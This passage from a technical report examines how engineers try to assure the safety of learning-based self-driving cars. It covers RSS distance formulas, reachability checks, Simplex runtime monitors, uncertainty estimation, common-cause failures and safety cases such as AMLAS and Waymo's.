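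For example, suppose a car that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a truck that can brake at only 4 m/s², with the other values unchanged. The formula gives a safe gap of 1.25 m. But if the truck brakes while the car is still accelerating, they collide after about 0.65 seconds, before the car has responded. The corrected formula from Koopman and colleagues gives 7.5 m.

The numbers in the formula are also uncertain. A car cannot measure the brakes and tyres of the vehicle ahead, and its own braking may be weaker than expected because of worn tyres, wet brakes, a hill or a bend. Conditions can also change while it is stopping. If a car keeps a 36 m gap because it can brake at 6 m/s², and then reaches wet leaves where it can brake at only 3 m/s², it would have needed about 77 m.

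Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the ODD into many smaller sets of conditions, such as flat dry roads and icy hills, and proving a safe distance for each. Dividing it this way makes the assumptions easier to inspect. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right set, so an assessor still needs evidence that it can, for example, recognise ice.

### Is RSS too cautious?

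Whether RSS makes a car drive too cautiously, as Schneider and colleagues say it can, depends largely on the values in the formula. If every car is 4.5 m long and travels at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour with gaps of 56.5 m and about 1,800 with gaps of 36 m. If a designer assumed that, on an icy road, the car behind would brake at 1 m/s² but the car in front could still brake at 8 m/s², the required gap would be 238 m.

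More moderate values give more familiar distances. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a response time of 0.6 s, acceleration of 5 m/s², and braking of 6 and 8 m/s². At 100 km/h, these values give a gap of 48 m, close to the German rule of thumb of 50 m. The values in the 56.5 m example would give 91 m at that speed.

Many drivers may not keep even an ordinary safe distance. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) examined over 14 million data points from recorded traffic and found that just over half of the drivers kept strictly to a legal safety distance, while most of the others fell only slightly short. These figures concern a traffic law rather than RSS, but they suggest that a car that always keeps a safe distance would stand out in some traffic.

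Another source of caution is that the basic distance formula accounts only for braking. As *ScenePilot* (2026) points out, a car that is too close to stop may still be able to steer around an obstacle. The fifth rule of RSS allows this, but engineers then also have to prove that the space beside the car is free.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye accept that someone has to balance caution against usefulness. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that drivers reasonably assume the car ahead will not brake like a racing car, and that the right balance varies between cultures. The researchers want regulators to set the values for such assumptions, which is sensible because the choice affects everyone on the road. But assuming that the car in front brakes less sharply shortens the gap by leaving the hardest stops out of the safety guarantee, and nobody can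 prove how many of those stops the public should accept.

### Checking every place a road user could reach

Reachability analysis applies similar reasoning to a particular planned path. Software calculates every position that another road user could reach in the next few seconds, given limits on their speed and acceleration. If the car's planned position never overlaps with one that another road user could reach at the same moment, the plan is safe as long as other road users stay within those limits.

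Suppose a pedestrian stands 3 m from the car's path and could run at 3 m/s. The car is 40 m away and travelling at 20 m/s. It will arrive in 2 seconds, but the pedestrian could be in its path after 1 second, so the planned path fails the check. If the car can brake at 6 m/s², it has to start braking within about a third of a second to stop in time. A car that applied this check to everyone on the pavement would make little progress in a city.

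Engineers therefore restrict what they assume other people might do. According to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), one established approach excludes behaviour for which the other road user alone would be to blame. This keeps the car moving, but it may also exclude a child running out between parked cars, a case where people most want the car to be careful.

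The calculation also has to be fast enough to repeat many times a second. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) speeds it up by training a neural network to calculate the reachable positions, and reports little loss of accuracy. But if the network leaves out even one position that a road user could reach, the proof no longer holds, so the network would itself need to be verified.

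### From pixels to a pedestrian

RSS and reachability analysis both start from a list of objects with positions and speeds, which a pure end-to-end design doesn't produce. Whatever software supplies the list, engineers need to show that the list is right, which is difficult because, as Salay and Czarnecki described, nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like.

Verifying a network is easier when its inputs have a clear meaning. One of the competition's standard problems uses small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe what the aircraft are doing, so an engineer can write a property directly in those terms. The individual pixels of a camera image have no such meaning. Even the smallest images in the steering study, at 84 by 28 pixels, have about 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible colour combinations. Almost all of them are meaningless noise,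 and there is no formula for identifying the ones that show a child.

This is why proofs about images usually start from one existing picture and allow small changes to it. They can show that a network which detects a particular child will still do so if the picture is slightly darker, but not that it will detect a different child.

*CAMUS* (2019) proposes using a simulator to supply the missing definition. If the simulator can place a pedestrian at any position, in any pose and light, "an image with a pedestrian" means any image it can produce by doing so. Engineers could then try to prove that the network detects the pedestrian in every such image. But the proof would apply only to the simulator's pedestrians, and a real person carrying a mattress might not resemble any of them. The steering study uses a limited version of this idea, since the simulator defines what fog looks like.

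Correct perception also depends on what earlier images showed. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives the example of object permanence, the principle that things continue to exist when briefly out of sight. Uber's software broke a similar principle when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it changed her label. According to the paper, tools for verifying image networks can handle large inputs but don't model how a scene changes over time. Tools that do usually work with only a few variables.

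Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use statistics instead of proof for perception. They propose using separate sensor systems, so that a dangerous error requires at least two to fail together. If two systems each failed independently in one hour out of 32,000, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Developers could feasibly test each system with around 100,000 hours of recorded driving. But this approach, like BMW's calculation, assumes that the systems fail independently.

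Another option is to state exactly what the proof needs from perception. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) studies aircraft landing and drone racing, where the vision software is far too complex for network verifiers. It treats that software as a black box and uses a contract, which limits how wrong the software's estimates may be. For a car, the contract might require perception to detect every vehicle ahead and measure its distance to within 1 m and its speed to within 1 m/s. In the first RSS example, allowing for these errors raises the safe gap from 56.5 m to about 60 m.

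A little extra distance is therefore enough to allow for small measurement errors, but no amount of it makes up for a vehicle or person that the software has not detected. If the network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, the car can follow every rule correctly for the objects on its list and still hit that person. Engineers have to use test images and test drives to check whether the contract holds on real streets.

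## Can a runtime safeguard make trust in the learned part unnecessary?

Developers who cannot prove that the learned part is safe could instead add a runtime monitor that checks each action it proposes. The monitor is simple enough to verify by conventional means. If an action could lead to danger, a fallback takes over, usually by braking. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats such safeguards as a practical complement to testing and proof where nobody can verify a learned system completely. The monitor then has to detect dangers that the learned part misses, early enough for the fallback to avoid them.

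### One control cycle

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered it for control systems. *GURU* (2026), which applies it to AI agents in engineering work, lists later uses in aircraft and spacecraft. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for self-driving cars called Perception Simplex. Its learned part can be any driving network. Its monitor uses a laser scanner (lidar) and a conventional algorithm that groups the measured points into solid objects.

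Imagine that a pedestrian in a dark coat is standing in the car's lane, 35 m ahead, and the network misses them. The car is travelling at 15 m/s, and each control cycle lasts 0.1 s:

1. The learned planner proposes to continue at 15 m/s.
2. The monitor calculates where this would put the car after 0.1 s, and whether the fallback could still stop it from there. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², stopping takes about 26.3 m.
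3. If there is enough room, the car carries out the proposal. Otherwise the fallback brakes.

The monitor accepts the first five proposals, which bring the car to 27.5 m from the pedestrian. The sixth would leave only 26 m, so the monitor rejects it, and the car stops just over a metre from the pedestrian.

As in the proof of RSS, the guarantee works by induction. The car starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, and the monitor never lets it leave such states. The argument doesn't depend on the network, so developers can retrain it without repeating the proof.

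The lidar has limits of its own. The algorithm will certainly detect an object of height y at distance x if:

y ≥ kx + b

The values of k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 m, the monitor would be guaranteed to detect an object 0.6 m high from 40 m away, which would allow a speed of about 19 m/s. For an object 0.3 m high, such as a person lying on the road, the distance would fall to 10 m and the speed to about 8 m/s. Choosing the lowest obstacle that the guarantee should cover therefore sets the car's top speed.

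Bansal and colleagues also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles either stand still or move away from the car. The guarantee would therefore not cover a pedestrian walking into the lane. They describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

### Adjusting the limits while driving

The monitor in this example assumes that the car can always brake at 6 m/s². Fraunhofer's dynamic risk management would adjust such limits during the drive. Schneider and colleagues describe a cycle in which the system monitors the car and its surroundings, analyses them, plans a response and carries it out. The analysis combines risk assessment, for which SINADRA is one method, with capability assessment, which determines what the car can currently do about the danger.

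Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, are a proposed method for capability assessment. Before release, safety experts write down which guarantees a system can give under which conditions, and check the argument behind each guarantee. While running, the system uses simple yes-or-no logic to determine which conditions hold.

The main example of ConSerts comes from farming. A baler can control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it, but the baler's manufacturer doesn't know how safe each make of tractor is. With ConSerts, the tractor reports which guarantees it can currently give, for instance against unwanted acceleration. The baler can combine these with its own certificate to set a suitable maximum speed.

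A car could use the same method to choose the braking value in the RSS formula. In this invented example, it travels at 20 m/s and the other values are the ones used earlier:

| Conditions confirmed by the car | Guaranteed braking | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes and tyres in good order, dry road | 6 m/s² | 36 m |
| Brakes and tyres in good order, wet road | 4 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| Minor brake fault | 3 m/s² | 77 m |

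An assessor can check every row of such a table before the car goes on sale, which is impossible with the millions of ratings that a learned risk estimator will produce. But engineers have to foresee which conditions need a row, and the car may need learned perception to tell whether the road is dry.

Schneider and colleagues think developers can build capability assessment with ordinary safety engineering. They consider it an open question whether AI-based risk models can ever be as dependable as conventional software, so they rely on a conventional last layer for safety. That reliance is hard to reconcile with adjusting the RSS distances, because if a learned estimate can shorten the gap from 56.5 m to 36 m, the last layer depends on that estimate. Engineers could prevent this by fixing a minimum gap that no learned part can change, but they would have to base it on worst-case assumptions,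 which dynamic risk management is supposed to avoid.

The method has made more progress off the road. Rasmus Adler, the project's manager, said in Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023) that it worked "very well" in simple environments such as warehouses, and that Hitachi planned to use it in driverless forklifts. His team was still adapting it to complex traffic. A forklift can usually stop and wait when its software cannot predict what a worker will do, but stopping on a motorway is often unsafe.

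### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Capability assessment must also cover the learned parts. A network trained mostly on clear days still produces an output in fog, and that output may contain no sign that it is unreliable.

An uncertainty wrapper is separate software that estimates how likely the network's current output is to be wrong. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) describes its two parts. A quality impact model estimates the effect of conditions such as darkness or rain, and a scope compliance model estimates the probability that the network is operating outside its intended use. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls an estimate "dependable" if it is a justified upper limit at a stated confidence level.

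For example, if a pedestrian detector made no errors on 300 independent test images of rainy nights, its error rate in those conditions is below about 1% with 95% confidence, so the wrapper reports 1% instead of zero. If there is also a 20% chance that the car has left the area the developers tested, and the wrapper counts every output there as wrong, the reported error rate rises to about 21%.

The 2023 paper extends the wrapper to series of measurements, because a car measures the same object many times. If a detector missed a pedestrian in 10% of images, independently, it would miss the same person in five successive images only once in 100,000 cases. But a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image because of a dark coat is likely to miss them in the next image for the same reason.

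SafeML instead measures how far current data differ from the training data. Aslansefat and colleagues introduced it, according to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025). Software records how each feature, such as brightness, was distributed in the training images. On the road, it collects a batch of recent images and compares their distribution with the recorded one. If 20% of the training images fell below a given brightness but 70% of the recent ones do, the difference at that level is 0.5. One simple measure of distance is the largest such difference at any level.

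*Keep your Distance* (2022) explains that a system could rely on the network when the result is below a chosen threshold and request more data when the result is slightly above it. *Q-SafeML* (2025) notes that SafeML is among the few techniques cited in DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, but that choosing the threshold is still difficult.

Collecting a batch of 100 images at ten a second also takes 10 seconds, in which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 200 m. This delay may be acceptable for fog that thickens gradually, but not for one pedestrian in a dark coat. Unusual images are also an imperfect sign of danger, because a network may steer well past a carnival parade and then miss a pedestrian on an ordinary street.

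### From warnings to estimates of risk

*ReSonAte*, the 2021 framework whose estimates correlated with simulated crashes, turns such warnings into a crash rate. Its "bow-tie" diagrams show which barriers can stop a threat from becoming a crash. In the driving example, the threats were pedestrians and vehicles in the car's path, and the barriers were the learned driver and a radar-based emergency brake:

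crash rate = threat rate × probability that the learned driver fails × probability that the emergency brake fails

If a threat appears once a minute, the learned driver fails 20% of the time, and the brake fails 10% of the time, the estimated crash rate is 0.02 per minute. If something then covers a camera and the learned driver's failure probability rises to 60%, the estimate triples to 0.06.

The developers compared these changing estimates with a fixed rate of 0.829 crashes a minute, the average over the same 608 simulated runs. The log likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the results, improved from −740.7 with the fixed rate to −709.8 with the changing estimates. The changing estimates made each outcome about 5% more probable on average. This gain is modest, but the fixed rate had the advantage of being calculated from the results it was used to predict. The risk calculation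 took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs lengthened each cycle from 0.024 s to 0.217 s. At 20 m/s, the car travels almost 4 m in the additional time.

Another way to estimate reliability is to collect evidence on the road while a safeguard limits the harm. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes running a learned component behind such a safeguard, or in "shadow mode", where it has no influence on the car. It divides the ODD into situations and counts successes and failures separately for each. If the car is 80% sure that it is in fog, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 of a failure in clear weather.

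They tried this with YOLOv12, a widely used type of object detector, on labelled pictures from a public collection of driving images. These are some of the results for people:

| Conditions | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

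Each estimate includes one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so 5 out of 22 becomes 6 out of 24. With so few cases, the true rate in fog could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 44%. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations into one overall figure, they got 65.3%, the same as the simple total, but with about 21 times as much remaining uncertainty. Engineers could collect more images of fog or exclude foggy dusk from the ODD.

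Like the table of test conditions that Kuwajima and colleagues proposed, the method can hide a weakness that cuts across its categories, such as trouble with dark clothing at night. Adding more conditions soon leaves most situations with hardly any data. The method's developers left the connection to runtime monitors for future work.

### When both channels fail together

ReSonAte's formula multiplies the failure probabilities of the barriers, which is correct only if they share no common cause of failure. A safeguard depends on the same assumption. Suppose that a learned planner and its safeguard each fail in one dangerous situation out of 10,000. If 5% of these failures have a cause that affects both, the result changes dramatically:

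| Failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | once in 100 million situations |
| 1% | about once in a million |
| 5% | about once in 200,000 |

If 5% of one channel's failures coincide with a failure of the other, joint failures are 500 times as frequent as they would be if the channels failed independently. Making each channel ten times more reliable would reduce joint failures only tenfold if that share stayed the same.

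To get close to a failure rate of one in 100 million, engineers would have to show that common causes account for no more than about one failure in 10,000. Showing this by direct testing with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 failures of one channel, none of them shared by the other, and therefore 300 million dangerous situations. By the zero-failure bound, testing the two channels as a pair would take just as many. Engineers therefore have to use what the channels do and don't have in common to argue that they fail independently.

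A safeguard and the function it checks may share components, most obviously perception, as the planner and the risk estimator do in the architecture that Schneider and colleagues propose. Bansal and colleagues prove that such sharing can defeat a safeguard. A fault in a shared component can affect both the safeguard and the function it checks, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

Running the safeguard as separate software is not enough. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says that a safety case must also examine any sensors, power, processors, memory, communication and timing that the safeguard shares with the learned part. Identical backup copies offer little protection against design errors. *GURU* reports that in nuclear plants, which have long relied on backup systems, the main concern about common-cause failure is software faults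 present in every copy. The usual defence is to design the redundant channels differently.

A monitor that shares the planner's perception can still be useful, because many errors happen after perception has worked. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a monitor called RiskMonitor on the internal signals of four end-to-end planners. They counted a plan as a collision if it came within 1 m of another road user in the recorded traffic. Between 10.6% and 20.7% of these collisions involved a road user the planner had not detected. In the rest, the planner had detected the road user and still planned a path too close to it.

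*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. When perception failures are rare, the accident rate depends mainly on how often the driving software and its monitors fail to respond to a hazard that perception has reported correctly.

### False alarms and unsafe stops

In simulated dangerous situations, braking whenever RiskMonitor raised an alarm reduced one planner's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. On recordings of ordinary driving, however, the better of its two versions could catch most collisions only by raising many false alarms:

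| False alarms | Collision episodes detected |
|---|---|
| One every 2 minutes | 34–54% |
| One every 30 seconds | 71–84% |

A car that braked for no reason every two minutes would be unusable and endanger the traffic behind it. The recordings contain only 50 minutes of driving, so Xiong and colleagues could not test a more tolerable rate, such as one false alarm an hour. Their planners also produced a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds. A better planner would create real danger much less often, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

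*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring how much a monitor improves safety, how much hazard remains and how much it reduces the car's availability. For example, if a planner would cause 20 collisions in 1,000 situations, a monitor might prevent 15, leave five and stop the car needlessly 50 times. A developer who reported only the 15 prevented collisions would make the monitor look better than it is.

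Even a justified stop can cause a crash. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in about 33 m. A truck following at the same speed that takes 1 s to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 70 m, so it will hit the car unless it is at least 37 m behind. Pulling over can be worse than staying still, as it was when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

Few designs come with a proof that their last resort is safe. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a runtime system that checks planned paths and looks for better ones, the car brakes if no path passes the check, but the braking itself doesn't have to pass. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, finds that researchers rarely connect their fail-safe manoeuvres to the minimal risk conditions that regulators define, or analyse how those manoeuvres depend on perception. Some planners do take the cautious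 approach of treating an area that the sensors cannot cover as occupied, but this requires the car to recognise the blind spot.

### Safe driving in the wrong place

A monitor also checks only the rules engineers have given it. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and a monitor that checks distances would have allowed this as long as nobody was in the way.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tried to cover a wider range of errors. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe, miss a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its fuel budget. If it rejects the command, the fallback keeps the car in its lane and slows down. They inserted faulty commands into a simple highway simulator and compared six arrangements, with 108 runs each:

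| Arrangement | Missions completed | Mission faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty planner alone | 44% | 0% |
| Monitor of the current mission state | 44% | 41% |
| Monitor of future driving safety | 48% | 0% |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 40% | 0% |
| Simplex | 44% | 0% |
| Monitor of future driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% |

ORCA and Simplex scored zero, as expected, because neither receives any information about checkpoints or restricted areas. Of the two mission monitors, the one that checked only the current state detected many faults but rescued no additional missions, because by the time it detected them it was often too late to recover.

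The new monitor acted in all 30 unsuccessful runs, but the fallback was not enough to save them. Of these runs, 24 included a failure of ordinary driving safety, while only nine involved late or missing detection of the mission fault. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the car needs better ways to recover, especially in dense traffic. In fault-free runs, the monitor rejected 1% to 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it checked.

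### Different sensors, several layers and milder responses

Giving the monitor its own sensor reduces the risk that it and the network will fail for the same reason. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less than it affects a camera, although a dark coat also reflects less of that light. But Perception Simplex can only detect that an object exists, not identify it. Developers can therefore rely on the safeguard instead of the network for a stationary obstacle that is tall enough, but not for a child on the pavement who may run into the road.

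Different monitors can catch different errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested three on camera images for landing aircraft. The first checked whether conditions were within the operational design domain (ODD), the second looked for images unlike the training data, and the third made finer judgements about the remaining images. Using all three improved safety by nearly the sum of their separate gains, but each added monitor made the system less available. A car with more monitors would likewise have to brake or slow down more often.

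A false alarm does less harm if the response is milder than a full stop. In Synergistic Simplex, the extension of Perception Simplex by Bansal and colleagues, the monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. It can also send the obstacle's position back to the planner to get a new path before it intervenes. An end-to-end network may be unable to use this input. The network in the main experiment couldn't, so the team tested replanning separately with another planner.

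The monitor relies on the learned system's lane detection to decide which lane an obstacle is in. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds when only obstacle detection fails, and they argue that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. But if both fail, the monitor may place an obstacle in the wrong lane and only release the accelerator when Perception Simplex would have braked. In their experiment, lane and obstacle detection used the same network and sensors, so a single cause such as glare could affect both.

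Engineers can prove that a monitor's own logic is correct. Rashid (2026) did this in *LeanSafeHRC* for a robot that works beside people, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The monitor rates each situation as safe, warning, danger or emergency, then lets the robot continue, slows it down, or triggers a protective stop or an emergency stop. Rashid proved that the monitor always chooses the mildest action its safety policy permits, and that the robot continues unrestricted only if the rating is safe.

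These proofs hold for every possible combination of inputs, which testing could not show. But Rashid tried the monitor on only seven example situations and has not yet connected it to a physical robot. The user chooses the safe distances, speeds and forces, and the proofs don't cover the sensors. If the sensors fail to report a person beside the robot and the other readings are normal, the monitor rates the situation as safe and lets the robot continue, as its proved rules require.

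## Can partial evidence be combined into a convincing safety argument?

A developer may have a proof that a monitor applies its rules correctly, image test results that suggest the car's sensors work, and a few million miles without a serious crash. None of these shows that the car is safe, but each supports part of that claim. A safety case sets out how the evidence supports the overall claim, so an assessor can see which parts lack support. It cannot replace missing evidence, and the safety cases published so far for learning-based driving systems contain much more argument structure than measured results.

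### A safety case for yielding to pedestrians

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car yields to pedestrians in its ODD". Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. It usually splits the claim into narrower ones that are easier to check, and it relies on assumptions, which are statements accepted without proof. Engineers often draw this as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

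Suppose the ODD is a city's streets in dry weather, at up to 15 m/s. The developer first has to make the claim precise enough to test, for instance by saying that the car fails to yield in at most one of 100,000 encounters. An invented case might then look like this:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Where the evidence runs out |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects pedestrians in view within 40 m | No misses in 3,000 independent test encounters | With 95% confidence, this shows only a miss rate below one in 1,000 |
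| It predicts who is about to cross | Recorded crossings | The recordings include few children running out |
| The planner yields to anyone who is crossing | A million simulated crossings | Real pedestrians may behave differently |
| The car can stop within 27 m | Brake tests and conventional safety engineering | Little is missing if the road is dry |
| The car recognises when it has left its ODD | Tests in rain and on ice | Nobody can list every unfamiliar condition |

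Strong evidence about the brakes can't make up for weak evidence about detection, because the car needs both to work. The limit of one failure in 100,000 also covers all five claims combined, so detection alone would have to fail less often than that.

The argument can fail even if every claim in the table is true. For example, a child might step onto a crossing from behind a parked van, 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. Even if the car detects the child at once, the planner decides to yield, and the brakes work perfectly, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay would still hit the child at about 14 m/s. The argument also needs a claim that the car slows down where its view is blocked.

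### From a list of prompts to a method for learned components

UL 4600, the non-prescriptive standard for autonomous products, requires an independently assessed safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance and operation. Developers have to address each item in its long lists of hazards and common mistakes, or explain why the item doesn't apply. An item about blocked views, for example, would help a team notice the problem with the van. *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems* describes the 2022 second edition as compatible with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles.

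For learned components, the University of York developed a more detailed method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages that run alongside development, and each provides a template for part of the argument. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a camera-based detector of stop signs:

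| Stage | What developers have to justify | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the car needs from the component | It finds a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 m, and places it within 1.2 m of its true position |
| 2. Requirements | That a target for the model captures those needs | A combined score for finding and locating signs of at least 0.90, across set ranges of weather, light, obstruction and damage |
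| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | The images come from Germany, so the team removes signs not used in the UK and adds artificial rain |
| 4. Learning | The choice of model and training method | The team weighs missed signs against false ones when choosing between trained models |
| 5. Verification | That the model works on data its developers haven't used | Separate images include difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light |
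| 6. Deployment | That the model still works in the car | The team repeats the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer, then monitors it in use |

The numbers here are illustrative, but a requirement that looks reasonable can involve a lot of work. The ranges in stage 2 produce 1,728 combinations of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage, although some may never occur. To show with 95% confidence that the detector finds at least 95% of signs in one combination, the team would need at least 59 independent images without a miss. Covering every combination would take about 102,000 images of stop signs.

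Another requirement in the example is that the detector must report false stop signs in fewer than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, this allows about 1,000 false detections an hour. The planner can avoid reacting to most of them by waiting until a sign is detected in several frames, but the detector may mistake an advertising board that looks like a stop sign for a real one in every frame.

AMLAS requires developers to write down why they consider their data and targets sufficient, so an assessor can dispute their reasons, but it doesn't define what would be sufficient. Paterson and colleagues list as open questions how to define precise safety metrics, justify the data requirements, and check that the evidence remains valid in use.

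AMLAS also assumes that earlier engineering has given the component the right requirements. A team could produce an excellent AMLAS case for a pedestrian detector even if the car never slows beside parked vans that could hide pedestrians. York's companion method, SACE, therefore covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings. Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with SACE or an industry-specific standard.

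### What Waymo has published

Waymo's goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes methods whose results the company reviews before deployment. After approving deployment, Waymo monitors whether its cars meet the metrics on which it based the approval. *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023), also from Waymo, introduces the tools the company uses to turn this work into a safety case.

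*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises Waymo's approach as layered, credible and dynamic. Waymo defines hazards and acceptance criteria for separate layers, such as the car's architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. It then uses a procedure called the Case Credibility Assessment to check whether the claims, arguments and evidence deserve trust. Before release, the conclusion that the car is safe enough is a prediction, and confidence in it is supposed to grow as the fleet drives.

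The public can read about this method and examine Waymo's mileage and crash data, as well as some regulatory filings. In one filing, Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated Passenger Safety Plan, dated January 2026, after the state had approved a larger ODD. But the plan is not the safety case, and the public can't inspect the completed case or the evidence behind a particular software release. For example, they can't find out how often Waymo allows its software to miss someone in a dark coat, or why it considers that acceptable.

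Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing its safety case and remote assistance programmes. According to EVMagz, a trade publication, the auditors examined how Waymo develops and maintains its safety case, including its policies, management and working practices. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows a proper process, but weaker evidence that the safety case's conclusion is true, because a company can follow a good process and still underestimate a danger.

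### Cases for end-to-end drivers

AMLAS works best for a component with a clear task, such as finding stop signs. An end-to-end driving system has no separate stop-sign detector, so *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) organises the argument around the development process instead. Most of the team works at the University of Warwick, and one member works at Wayve, a British company whose AV2.0 system drives with a single neural network.

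They build on Assurance 2.0, a method devised by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It adds defeaters, which are recorded reasons why a claim might be false. Developers must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk. The method also uses side claims to justify steps in the reasoning. For example, a developer who replaces "the car is safe" with "the car meets its requirements" needs a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. This side claim is extremely hard to support for a learned driver, because nobody can completely specify even what a pedestrian looks like.

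Chen and colleagues divide the work into 15 steps, from gathering requirements to maintaining cars on the road. At each step, developers make claims about the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation involved, and then about the quality of the evidence for each. This produces at least 150 small cases.

In the published parts of the case for AV2.0, the developer would support the claim that suitable people plan the tests with the test manager's résumé and a report checking it against criteria for qualifications and experience. The evidence for monitoring after release consists of documents describing the methods and reports from audits of those documents. The paper gives no failure rates or test results for AV2.0. Its worksheets have columns for claims, evidence and checks on the evidence, but none for defeaters.

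Completing the worksheets would help a company notice a skipped step, but a well-qualified and carefully audited team can still build a car that fails to detect pedestrians at dusk. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their current criteria for judging evidence are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence.

Vision-language-action (VLA) models create another difficulty because they can take verbal instructions as well as camera images. A passenger might tell the car to reverse when a child is behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two argument patterns, or reusable templates. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. A safety case needs both because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first claim.

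Yu and colleagues tried the patterns on SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator. They extended a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) to include safe outcomes as well as hazards, and considered nine situations, such as overtaking, changing lanes and reversing. Their procedure is to split the claims until they can attach evidence from the system's existing documentation.

This showed that the patterns can organise a case for a language-guided driver. Yu and colleagues reported no new measurements, such as the share of dangerous instructions that SimLingo rejected. That share would also depend on perception, because "reverse" is dangerous only if something is in the way, and the case lists a camera as SimLingo's sensor. They argue for accepting safe instructions partly so that the car avoids penalty points, which matter for a simulator score but not for safety on the road.

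### How confident should an assessor be?

Developers may not know how well their measurements apply to the road. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses "assurance uncertainty" for a lack of knowledge about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. This includes the unknown difference between the estimated failure rate and the actual rate in use. As with the simulated cut-ins, more tests won't reduce this difference if they contain the wrong mix of conditions.

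To describe such doubts, Burton and Herd use a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow. Applied to pedestrian detection, it looks like this:

| Source of doubt | Example |
|---|---|
| Chance in the world itself | A pedestrian may or may not step out |
| Imprecise estimates | The team has tested only 3,000 encounters |
| Incomplete evidence | The tests include nobody in a wheelchair |
| Poor understanding of what produces the results | Nobody knows why the network misses certain people |

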